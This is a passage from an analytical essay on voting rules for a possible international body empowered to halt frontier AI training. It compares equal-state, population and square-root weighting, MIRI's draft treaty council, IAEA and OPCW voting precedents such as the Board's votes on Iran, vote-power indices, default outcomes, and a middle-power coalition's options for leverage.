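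The session's co-chairs then wrote a summary, which the UN published in September. The summary is their own account of the discussion and does not commit any government. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Stack expects it to move towards international regulation, but points out that the UN has very little power to enforce rules directly. The UN usually gives states a place to negotiate treaties, which they can decide whether to ratify.

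For now, every state can take part in the UN's non-binding work on AI, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a training halt. The Security Council is the UN organ that can give binding orders to states, and it held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. The United States and China, the two frontier states, each have a veto there and can block any such order.

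### Equal states, unequal populations

Giving every state one vote represents people very unequally. India has about 5,100 times as many inhabitants as Barbados, so if each country has one vote, each Barbadian in effect has about 5,100 times the representation of each Indian.

The 97 least populous UN members have about 280 million people between them, or 3.4 per cent of humanity, based on the UN's population estimates for 2024. They make up a majority of the 193 members, so if each state had one vote, they could in principle outvote the other 96, which have nearly all the world's people. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or 129 states, would help only a little, because the 129 least populous members have less than 9 per cent of the world's people.

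This worst case is very unlikely. The 97 include Singapore, Israel, Eritrea, Switzerland and Tuvalu, which have no obvious common interest in AI and few in other areas. Real majorities would nearly always include some large countries. Still, a rule that lets states with 3 or 4 per cent of the world's population stop a technology that the rest want is hard to defend as democratic. The same majority could also vote to let training continue against the wishes of everyone else.

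Weighting votes by population is the obvious fix, but it would give the seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) a majority on their own. Barbados would have about one vote in 29,000, and its government might reasonably see little point in attending.

The British mathematician Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Suppose each country decides its position by a national vote. One citizen changes the result only when the others are evenly split. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an even split falls in proportion to the square root of the population. A citizen of a country with four times the population therefore has half the chance of deciding the national vote. To make up for this, the larger country needs twice the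 power in the international body, not four times.

The table applies the three rules to all UN members, treating each state's weight as a rough guide to its power.

| Rule | India's votes for each vote of Barbados | Share held by the United States and China | Share held by the 97 least populous states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Square root of population | 72 | 7% | 17% |
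| Population | 5,100 | 22% | 3% |

Penrose's rule gives small states some influence without letting them control decisions. But the case for it depends on citizens deciding what their government does. China's citizens don't choose their national government in competitive elections, so giving China more votes because it has 1.4 billion people doesn't give those people more influence. The same objection applies to weighting votes directly by population. It also raises the question of whether democracies' votes should count for more, but giving them more weight would make a universal treaty almost impossible to negotiate.

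A body could also require two majorities at once, one of states and one of population. The Council of the European Union passes most laws with the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. A worldwide version of this rule would stop the 97 smallest states from deciding anything alone. But India and China together have just over 35 per cent of the population of UN members, so they could block any proposal unless the rule also copied the EU's requirement that at least four states join in blocking.

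Defenders of equal votes reply, more basically, that a state is more than its population. Barbados, with 280,000 people, has its own laws and a government responsible for what happens to it. If votes depended only on population, large countries could decide its future without ever needing its agreement. This argument seems right for rules that would destroy a country's ability to govern itself. It is less convincing for a temporary halt, which would leave Barbados's institutions much as they were and deny people everywhere some benefits of AI for a while.

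A plain rule of one state, one vote also treats starting a halt and extending it alike. If training continues when it should have stopped, the damage may be permanent, while a mistaken halt can be lifted later. That is a reason to let a relatively small share of humanity start a short halt and to require much broader support for extending it.

How much governments mind these differences may depend on which rule favours them. In arguing for a permanent seat, Lamola noted that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and more than a quarter of UN members. Equal voting therefore currently gives African governments more weight than voting by population would.

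### Whether people prefer inclusive rules

All of this depends on whether fairer rules would make a global body more acceptable. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera tested what people want from such rules in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022). They surveyed people in Argentina, India, Russia, Spain and the two frontier states, China and the United States.

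The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent compared hypothetical versions of the UN that differed in up to nine ways, including how much authority the organisation had over states and who controlled its decisions. They varied these features at random, so they could estimate how much each one raised or lowered support regardless of the others. This is more informative than asking people whether they like fair representation, since almost everyone would say yes.

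Respondents widely favoured keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also favoured giving control to UN organs that would represent each member state's citizens more directly. These preferences lend some support to a strong and inclusive deciding body, but they don't quite amount to support for giving each government one vote. An elected chamber would come closer to what respondents preferred than a conference of ambassadors.

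Support for a reform also varied with whether the respondent's own country would gain or lose influence. This matters for AI because moving from a two-power council to a universal vote would reduce the formal influence of the United States and China more than that of any other country. None of the six countries in the experiment is small, so the results don't show how people in a small state such as Barbados would react to a rule weighted by population.

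*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports a separate survey experiment that comes closer to the question of acceptance. The researchers gave respondents in four countries different descriptions of international bodies and asked how much confidence they had in them. Both fair procedures and good results raised confidence, although the effects differed across economic, climate and health policy.

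Neither experiment was about AI, and neither tested whether people would accept a decision that they disagreed with and that harmed their interests. An American who likes the idea of a more representative UN might feel differently if it ordered her employer to stop work. The results suggest that including more people would win a deciding body some goodwill, even in the frontier states, but they don't show whether that goodwill would last through an actual halt.

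## The view that a council should mix reserved and elected seats

A possible compromise between a two-power council and a universal conference is a small council in which the strongest states have reserved seats and the others compete for the rest. A two-power council would leave 191 states without a vote, while under a universal conference the United States and China would be expected to obey majorities made up mostly of states that train no advanced models. The mixed council is supposed to keep the powers in while giving other states votes that can change the result.

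It is hard for a council to decide quickly and also protect states from decisions that go against them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives one reason, taken from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. The more votes a decision needs, the longer it takes to reach, but the fewer states can lose by it. Forethought calls its overview a rough note, much of it based on conversations with language models, but this trade-off is easy to check. On a council of fifteen, a decision that needs eight votes can leave up to seven members on the losing side. Requiring all fifteen to agree prevents this, but it also lets any one member block a decision.

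### A council of fifteen

The most detailed version of the compromise for AI is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Article III* sets out the seats and votes. Its text on the website was the same in April 2026 as in December 2025, although other MIRI researchers had by then published their two-member version. The drafters say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. They chose wide membership to show what could work if leaders around the world recognised the danger, and they mention starting with only the United States and China as an alternative.

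The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three parts. Every party has one vote in the Conference, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects members of the Executive Council. The Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others, elected by region for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, does the daily work and proposes changes to the limits on training.

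Each Council member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Members first try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail within 24 hours, they vote, and a majority of those present and voting is enough. It takes a two-thirds majority to appoint or remove the Director-General or to grant an exception to the ban on the largest training runs.

Under these rules the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. When all fifteen vote, an ordinary decision needs eight votes, so the elected members could win even if two of them voted the other way. They could also reach a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes, on their own. The permanent members could not stop the Council from meeting by staying away, because the quorum is ten. If only the elected members attended, six votes would carry an ordinary decision. To win an ordinary vote, the permanent members would need the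 support of three elected members if the other seven all voted against them.

If the Council decides that a country has broken the treaty, it can require that country to give up AI hardware. The draft sets no special majority for this, so eight members could order the United States to surrender chips.

In practice the ten would come from different regions and might seldom agree. The Director-General also has some control over what they vote on, because changes to the training limits start as proposals from the Secretariat. Most countries would rarely hold one of the ten seats. If all 193 UN members joined and the 188 without permanent seats took equal turns, each would serve two years in every 38 or so. The rest of the time, Barbados would rely on its vote in the Conference and on whichever neighbour held a seat for the region.

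### Permanent seats from 1945

The reserved seats go to the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France because the founders of the UN made them permanent members of the Security Council in 1945. (The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971.) Only the United States and China are frontier states. France has a near-frontier company and Britain has an institute that tests advanced models, but Russia has no frontier developer and lacks the control over chip supply that the Netherlands and Japan have.

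The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and India would have to win elections to get seats, and Taiwan could not stand for election. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest that Taiwan follow the AI treaty without being a party to it, much as it does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar arrangement for AI would open its chip factories to inspectors but give it no vote.

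The drafters defend their choice by noting that the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states are also the Security Council's permanent members, and that the NPT would probably have failed without them. But that reasoning supports reserving seats for the states that have the dangerous technology, which for AI would mean two seats, not five.

A better argument for reserving seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council is that enforcement may depend on them. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try before using force against a country that is building superintelligence, and any of the five could veto the Security Council's response. All five also have nuclear weapons, so coercing any of them would be very dangerous. It might therefore be worth reserving a seat for Russia even if it never trains a frontier model.

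The list of reserved seats would be extremely difficult to change later, because the five seats are in the main text of the treaty and a single party can defeat an amendment to that text by objecting. France could protect its seat this way even if its AI industry disappeared. The regional division of the elected seats would be easier to change, because it would be in an annex that the Conference can revise if the Council recommends it.

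### Seats that follow an industry

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also give some states a better chance of a seat than others. Their founding treaties identify these states by criteria rather than by name, so the membership can change as countries' industries do.

Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice, the board designates 13 members this way for one-year terms, though the leading nuclear countries keep their seats year after year. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms.

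The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Executive Council has 41 members elected for two years: nine from Africa, nine from Asia, five from Eastern Europe, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, ten from Western Europe and similar countries elsewhere, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America. Sixteen of these seats normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their region. Africa has three of the 16, so a state can qualify by leading its region even if it doesn't rank high in the world.

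| | Draft AI council | IAEA Board | OPCW council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 15 | 35 | 41 |
| For named states | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| For states that meet a technical or industrial criterion | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Other elected seats | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Usual majority on matters of substance | More than half of those voting | More than half of those voting | Two-thirds of all members |

An AI council modelled on the IAEA Board would have designated seats for the United States and China and probably for Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, depending on how it measured AI capability. Assigning seats by capability would keep up with the technology better than a fixed list like the Security Council's permanent members, chosen in 1945. But it would also reward governments for advancing their AI, which is awkward in a body meant to hold training back. The OPCW's industry-based method is easier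 to adapt, because the relevant industry could include chip-making and data centres, which would let the Netherlands qualify through ASML even if it trained no models.

A criterion offers less security than a named seat, however. In November 2023 Russia, which once declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council. If China lost an election to an AI council, it might stop cooperating with inspectors. A named seat therefore seems safer than an election for the two countries whose cooperation a halt requires.

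Changing the size of a council can also be difficult. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but by 2025 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

### How the IAEA Board has voted on Iran

The Board's recent votes on Iran are examples of a mixed council voting when its strongest members disagree. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had not complied with its obligation to account for its nuclear material. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), from the news site PanARMENIAN.Net, lists how each of the 35 members voted, and DW reports the same totals.

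| Type of state | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| India and Pakistan, nuclear-armed but outside the NPT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other states in Europe and the Caucasus, with Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other states in Africa, Asia and Latin America | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

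The United States, Britain and France voted for the resolution, while China and Russia voted against it. Of the 17 developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, counting India and Pakistan, ten abstained. Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco voted in favour, and Burkina Faso voted against.

The resolution could have passed without any of them. Abstentions don't count under the Board's rules, so 12 of the 22 votes cast were enough, and the United States, Britain, France and the states in the table's third row cast 15 in favour. Even if the ten abstaining states had all voted against it, it would have passed by 19 votes to 13. To defeat it, those ten would also have needed at least three of its four supporters in Africa and Latin America to switch sides.

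Other votes followed much the same pattern. A June 2024 resolution passed by 20 votes to two with 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) reports a count of 19 to three with 12 abstentions that November. The count was the same in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

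On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, and Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Some of the extra support may have come from new members rather than changed minds. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for the resolution's four proposers, thanks 13 co-sponsors, five of which (Chile, Lithuania, Peru, Portugal and Romania) had not been on the Board in June 2025.

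These results depended heavily on how the Board treats abstentions. Under the OPCW's rule, a resolution would have needed votes from 24 of the 35 members, so an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against. All of these resolutions would have failed, with the one in September 2026 falling one vote short. The draft AI treaty follows the IAEA in leaving abstentions out of the count, so if five of the fifteen council members abstained, six votes would be enough to change a training limit.

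The IAEA precedent has a serious weakness. The Board mostly judges countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, because the NPT requires only states without them to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations* mentions this distinction. Besides Iran, the Board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Syria in breach of their obligations, and the NPT recognises none of them as a nuclear-weapon state. A training halt would instead bind the two strongest states in AI. The nuclear equivalent would be for the Board to order the United States to stop enriching uranium, and the Board has never tried anything like that.

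China also loses little when the Board outvotes it, because the Board needs the Security Council for the strongest measures. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour write that the Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision and can veto any new measure. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November that Iran had still not given inspectors access to its declared nuclear material.

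The powers can tolerate losing votes on the Board partly because they keep their vetoes elsewhere. The draft AI council could order penalties itself, so the United States and China would have much more reason to worry about being outvoted. The OPCW is a closer parallel in this respect because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons for everyone, but its council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members to decide substantive matters.

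### Measuring the power of a vote

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure how much each member's vote would be worth under different rules. Their measure counts the orders in which members might join a coalition, while the Banzhaf index counts combinations of members.

Suppose the members of a council come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose support meets the last requirement for the proposal to pass is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the members' indices always add up to 100 per cent.

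Fifteen members can line up in about 1.3 trillion different orders, but we can work out the index without listing them.

If all fifteen members have equal votes and a proposal needs any eight, the eighth member to support it is always pivotal. Each member is equally likely to be eighth, so each has 1/15 of the power, or 6.7 per cent. The ten elected members together have two-thirds of the power.

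Now give the council the Security Council's rule, under which a proposal needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. An elected member can be pivotal only if it joins ninth and all five permanent members have already joined. The chance that the first eight to join include all five is:

8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13 × 5/12 × 4/11 = 0.0186, or 1.86 per cent.

If the 15 members of the UN Security Council vote for a resolution in random order, all five permanent members are among the first eight in 1.86 per cent of orders. The ninth member is then an elected one, and its vote completes the nine needed to pass the resolution. If power is measured by how often a member casts the deciding vote, the ten elected members share this 1.86 per cent, or 0.19 per cent each. The five permanent members share the other 98.14 per cent, or 19.6 per cent each. A permanent member therefore has about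 105 times the power of an elected one, though each has a single vote.

Another possibility is to give vetoes only to the United States and China and to require eight votes in all. One of the other thirteen members is pivotal only if both veto holders are among the first seven to join, and the chance of that is 7/15 × 6/14, or one in five. The thirteen therefore share 20 per cent of the power, about 1.5 per cent each, and the two veto holders have 40 per cent each. Russia, Britain and France would keep their reserved seats but have no more power than the elected members.

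The last rule is a double majority, which requires three of the five permanent members and six of the ten elected ones. International bodies for seabed mining and the ozone layer already require majorities in more than one group of states. To find the index, look at the first eight members to join:

- If they include three or more permanent members, they include at most five elected ones. The permanent members' majority is complete, so an elected member will be pivotal.
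- If they include two or fewer permanent members, they include at least six elected ones. The elected members' majority is complete, so a permanent member will be pivotal.

There are 6,435 ways to choose eight members from fifteen. Of these, 45 include no permanent member, 600 include one and 2,100 include two. A permanent member is therefore pivotal in 2,745 cases, or 42.7 per cent, which is 8.5 per cent for each of the five. The ten elected members share the remaining 57.3 per cent, or 5.7 per cent each.

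| Rule | United States and China, each | Russia, Britain and France, each | Elected members, each | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any eight votes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | Any eight members |
| Nine votes, with five vetoes | 19.6% | 19.6% | 0.19% | One permanent member, or seven elected ones |
| Eight votes, with two vetoes | 40% | 1.5% | 1.5% | The United States or China, or any eight others |
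| Double majority | 8.5% | 8.5% | 5.7% | Three permanent members, or five elected ones |

Elected members have little power whenever any state has a veto, but they have far less with five vetoes than with two. If only the two frontier states had vetoes, an elected member's power would rise about eightfold, from 0.19 to 1.5 per cent, while Russia, Britain and France would lose their vetoes.

The double majority looks like the fairest compromise of the four. Most of the permanent members, or half of the elected ones, can block any decision. But the rule may not reassure the two countries that matter most, the frontier states of the United States and China. Even together they couldn't block a proposal, because Russia, Britain and France could supply the three permanent votes it needed.

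### What the index leaves out

The calculation assumes that every order of joining is equally likely, although in real councils some states usually vote together. Such blocs may change the results only slightly. If the United States, Britain and France always voted together under the equal-votes rule, and China and Russia did the same, the first group's share of the power would rise from 20 to 22.7 per cent and the second's from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. The elected members would still have almost 64 per cent, provided they acted separately.

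Control over the agenda could matter more. Under the draft AI treaty, a majority that wanted a lower training limit would usually have to wait for the Director-General to propose one. The index also leaves out how much each state stands to lose, and it treats a vote on the budget the same as a vote on whether to stop the world's most valuable training run.

The most important omission is the threat to leave. If the United States lost a vote on a halt and withdrew, its companies could go on training, and China would have little reason to keep its own halt in place. Other members would know this before they voted, so the United States and China might each have something close to a veto, whatever the treaty provides. The real distribution of power might be nearer to 40 per cent for each of those two and 1.5 per cent for each other member than to 6.7 per cent for every member.

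The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice, as in the two-member version. To discourage states from leaving, it also requires them to remove their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from their territory during that year, or put them permanently out of use. This would probably restrain Brazil, but it is less likely to restrain the United States, because a government that had decided to ignore a halt would presumably ignore the rule about its chips too.

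It might therefore be better to give the United States and China formal vetoes. If they can defeat any halt by leaving, formal vetoes take little real power from the other states and may keep both countries in the body, where the others can see the evidence and press them to explain themselves. The argument against this is that leaving a treaty is public and damaging, so a government might hesitate to do it over one decision but cast a veto without much thought.

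### What happens if the council does not decide

The index is also the same whatever the council is voting on. Under the Security Council's rule, a permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the power whether the vote is on stopping a training run or on allowing it. For the people affected, how the question is worded could matter more than how the seats are divided.

Suppose an American company wants to train a model, and the American government supports it, but the other fourteen members of a council that votes by the Security Council's rules are opposed. If training may go ahead until the council votes to halt it, the United States vetoes the halt and training continues. If the company needs the council's permission, the proposal to grant it gets only one vote and training cannot start. If France were the only objector, it could veto permission but could not get a halt passed. In each case,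 the outcome is the default, meaning what happens when the council fails to act.

The default matters less when the required majority is small. If a simple majority decides and all fifteen members vote for or against, one side must win, so the wording of the question doesn't change the result. If a decision needs ten votes, any six members can preserve the default, and if some members have vetoes, any one of them can preserve it alone.

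The draft AI treaty allows some training runs by default and bans others. A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must report the run and wait, but may proceed if the agency has not replied after 30 days. The agency can extend this period any number of times, although the government concerned can appeal against excessive delay. Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned unless two-thirds of the Council approves an exception, so six members could block a run.

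This protection has a gap. A government with eight supporters could not get an exception for its company, but the same eight could approve a higher limit for everyone if the Secretariat proposed it. The draft could close the gap by requiring a two-thirds vote to raise the limit and a simple majority to lower it.

Iran's case shows how much defaults can matter. The UK government argues in its statement that the IAEA's statute obliged the Board to report Iran once it had found a breach in June 2025. But no report could go to the UN in New York until the Board voted to send one. The Board put off doing so at four later meetings, so the default of not reporting protected Iran for almost fifteen months.

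A different default worked against Iran at the Security Council. In 2015 the Council suspended its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal that limited the country's nuclear programme. To keep a future Russian or Chinese veto from blocking the sanctions' return, the resolution reversed the usual procedure. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025.

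Iran's supporters now needed the Council to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. One came to a vote in September and fell short of the nine votes required, though Pakistan was among those that voted for it, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which also failed. Britain was among the countries that voted against it, according to United Nations coverage. Even if either proposal had won nine votes, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it. The sanctions returned, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

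A year later the ordinary default applied again, so although the Board had reported Iran, new sanctions would need a Council resolution. Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* reflects the general expectation that none would pass. The same five countries had vetoes in both 2025 and 2026, but the vetoes could protect Iran only in 2026.

Russia and China accepted the reversed default in advance as part of a larger bargain, which suggests that an AI treaty could contain one too. But that default applied to sanctions on Iran, and it would be harder to persuade the United States and China to accept one that stopped their own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging example, because its surprise inspections go ahead in any member state unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes within twelve hours to prevent them.

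A treaty can also change the required majority over time. According to Forethought, important decisions at Intelsat, the satellite organisation, originally needed votes worth 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the United States had to find some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet without Europe. This made it harder for the Europeans to block a decision indefinitely.

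An AI treaty might combine these ideas by letting a trigger finding start a halt automatically and leaving the council to decide how long it lasts. The effect of a double majority would then depend largely on whether the treaty made the halt continue or expire by default. If the halt continued until the council voted to end it, three permanent members or five elected ones could keep training stopped indefinitely. If it expired after ninety days unless the council renewed it, the same small groups could let training resume by blocking renewal.

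## The view that states outside the frontier should form their own coalition

A two-power council, a universal conference and a mixed council would all need American and Chinese consent before they could stop a training run in either country. Some writers think states without frontier AI should not wait for that consent. They propose that these states draw up their own agreement against dangerous training, press both powers to respect it, and let them join later on terms the founders have already set.

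Writers on AI often call these states middle powers. Schwab and colleagues point out that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means. Here it means a country that can't win the race to build the most advanced AI and can't on its own make a superpower stop.

### The gamble on a protector

Alex Amadori and colleagues set out the idea in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They start with an alternative they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country such as Japan or Germany stays close to a superpower and hopes to be spared.

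The wager succeeds only if the protector wins the race, keeps control of the AI it builds, and respects its allies' independence once it is too far ahead for anyone to resist. An AI that escaped control would threaten the protector's allies as much as its enemies. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, all three would be met only about half the time. An ally has little influence over any of them.

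The argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon. If it isn't, no protector gains that kind of lead, and an alliance with the United States is worth as much as before. The argument also doesn't show that a coalition is the better choice, since its members would risk the protection they have now.

### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

Under the plan, the agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Governments could sign early to show their willingness, without having to confront a superpower before the group was large enough to matter.

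The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* (2026) presents a proposal by Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, for a bloc with around 30 per cent of global GDP. Its members would be Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The table compares this D7 with two other groups, using approximate IMF figures for 2025 GDP and UN population estimates for 2024.

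| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries whose leaders launched the Finnish-Norwegian call | 15% | 6% | No |
| The proposed D7 | 30% | 9% | No |
| The European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Without India, the D7 would need at least four more members, all very populous. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together would just be enough. The rich democracies therefore couldn't start the agreement on their own, which gives developing countries some power over its terms. According to CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the EU have already taken their ideas for a coalition to New Delhi. Those ideas go well beyond AI, and India has claimed that every nation has a right to develop its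 own AI models.

Members would submit to the kind of monitoring described in MIRI's draft treaty. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.

Members would make many of their hardest decisions in advance. The agreement would list red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each, so a superpower could see which penalty it would face for crossing the next line. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that retaliation would not fall on one country alone.

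Somebody would still have to rule that a line had been crossed, possibly in an American or Chinese lab that the coalition's inspectors could not enter. A superpower can also choose which member to punish. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, carmakers began to run short of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. To share losses like these, the other members would have to compensate the one that was punished.

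In extreme cases, the plan would let members claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the most dangerous AI research amounts to an armed attack. Many governments would reject that reading of international law. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither would find a threat to bomb its data centres very believable.

Amadori and colleagues concede that even full economic isolation might fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach. They want the coalition to form before then, while trade pressure might still be enough. They hope that as the coalition grows, each superpower will see that it could join and isolate the other. China might have more reason to join first, because a halt would stop the American companies that lead the race.

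### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much milder statement on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the Dutch government also published. The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It says governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

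The call to convene states falls far short of a way to halt training, because it doesn't specify what the states could order or how they would vote. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the IAEA's board can at least find a state in breach of its obligations.

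At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, and another was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The list includes Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, as well as the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all have some control over chips or data-centre sites. India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France were absent, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, so the call began without most of the largest economies outside the frontier. One more country had joined by Stanciuc's report the next day, and others followed that autumn.

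WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the call on the day it launched. Washington took a different course with the White House accord, which six American companies signed eight days later. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" but leaves room for later laws.

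More proposals followed in October. Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that Norway's government was working on a national strategy for AI safety. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for advanced AI with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) adds that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an "international technology stability council". But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, less than three weeks after von der Leyen had signed a call for further measures.

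### What a coalition could withhold

A coalition that wanted to force a halt would need to withhold something developers couldn't replace. The best-known candidate is the chip-making machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. Stopping sales would work slowly, because factories take months to install a new machine and then use it for years. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would disrupt production sooner, probably within months. Most of the damage would fall on factories that supply American companies, since the Dutch government already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The US government could retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of those machines, in San Diego.

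Chip fabrication is closer to the training itself. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors that American AI companies use, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with them. Suppose a developer's stock of chips normally doubles every ten months, while better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Together these multiply the developer's effective computing power by about seven each year. If chip deliveries stopped completely, the developer would keep its existing chips and still gain threefold a year from better methods, so a hundredfold gain would take a little over four years instead of a little under two and a half.

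A total chip embargo might delay developers by less than two years, which would be valuable but wouldn't halt training. Taiwan also seems unlikely to take part, because it relies on American weapons and political support against China. South Korea has close security ties to the United States too, and hosts about 28,500 American troops.

Governments that host data centres can act fastest, because cutting the electricity stops a training run at once. But developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and could resume elsewhere. According to the UN panel's figures, at most a tenth of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China. A government that cut the power could also expect Washington to refuse it licences for more chips.

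Minerals look like an even weaker source of leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, which shows that a poor country can use this leverage. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys. Chip-making uses small amounts of most rare metals, and factories can build up stocks, so a cut-off might take many months to affect training. Chinese companies own most of the large Congolese cobalt mines, and the government has relied on American mediation in its conflict with Rwanda.

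Closing a market is quick and needs no special technology. Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country at the end of March 2023, and the company restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. The ban changed the product, but nothing suggests that it interrupted training. Losing the EU market, with its 450 million people, would cost developers far more revenue, although investors could keep paying for training while sales fell. The United States might also retaliate, since in August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that regulate American technology companies.

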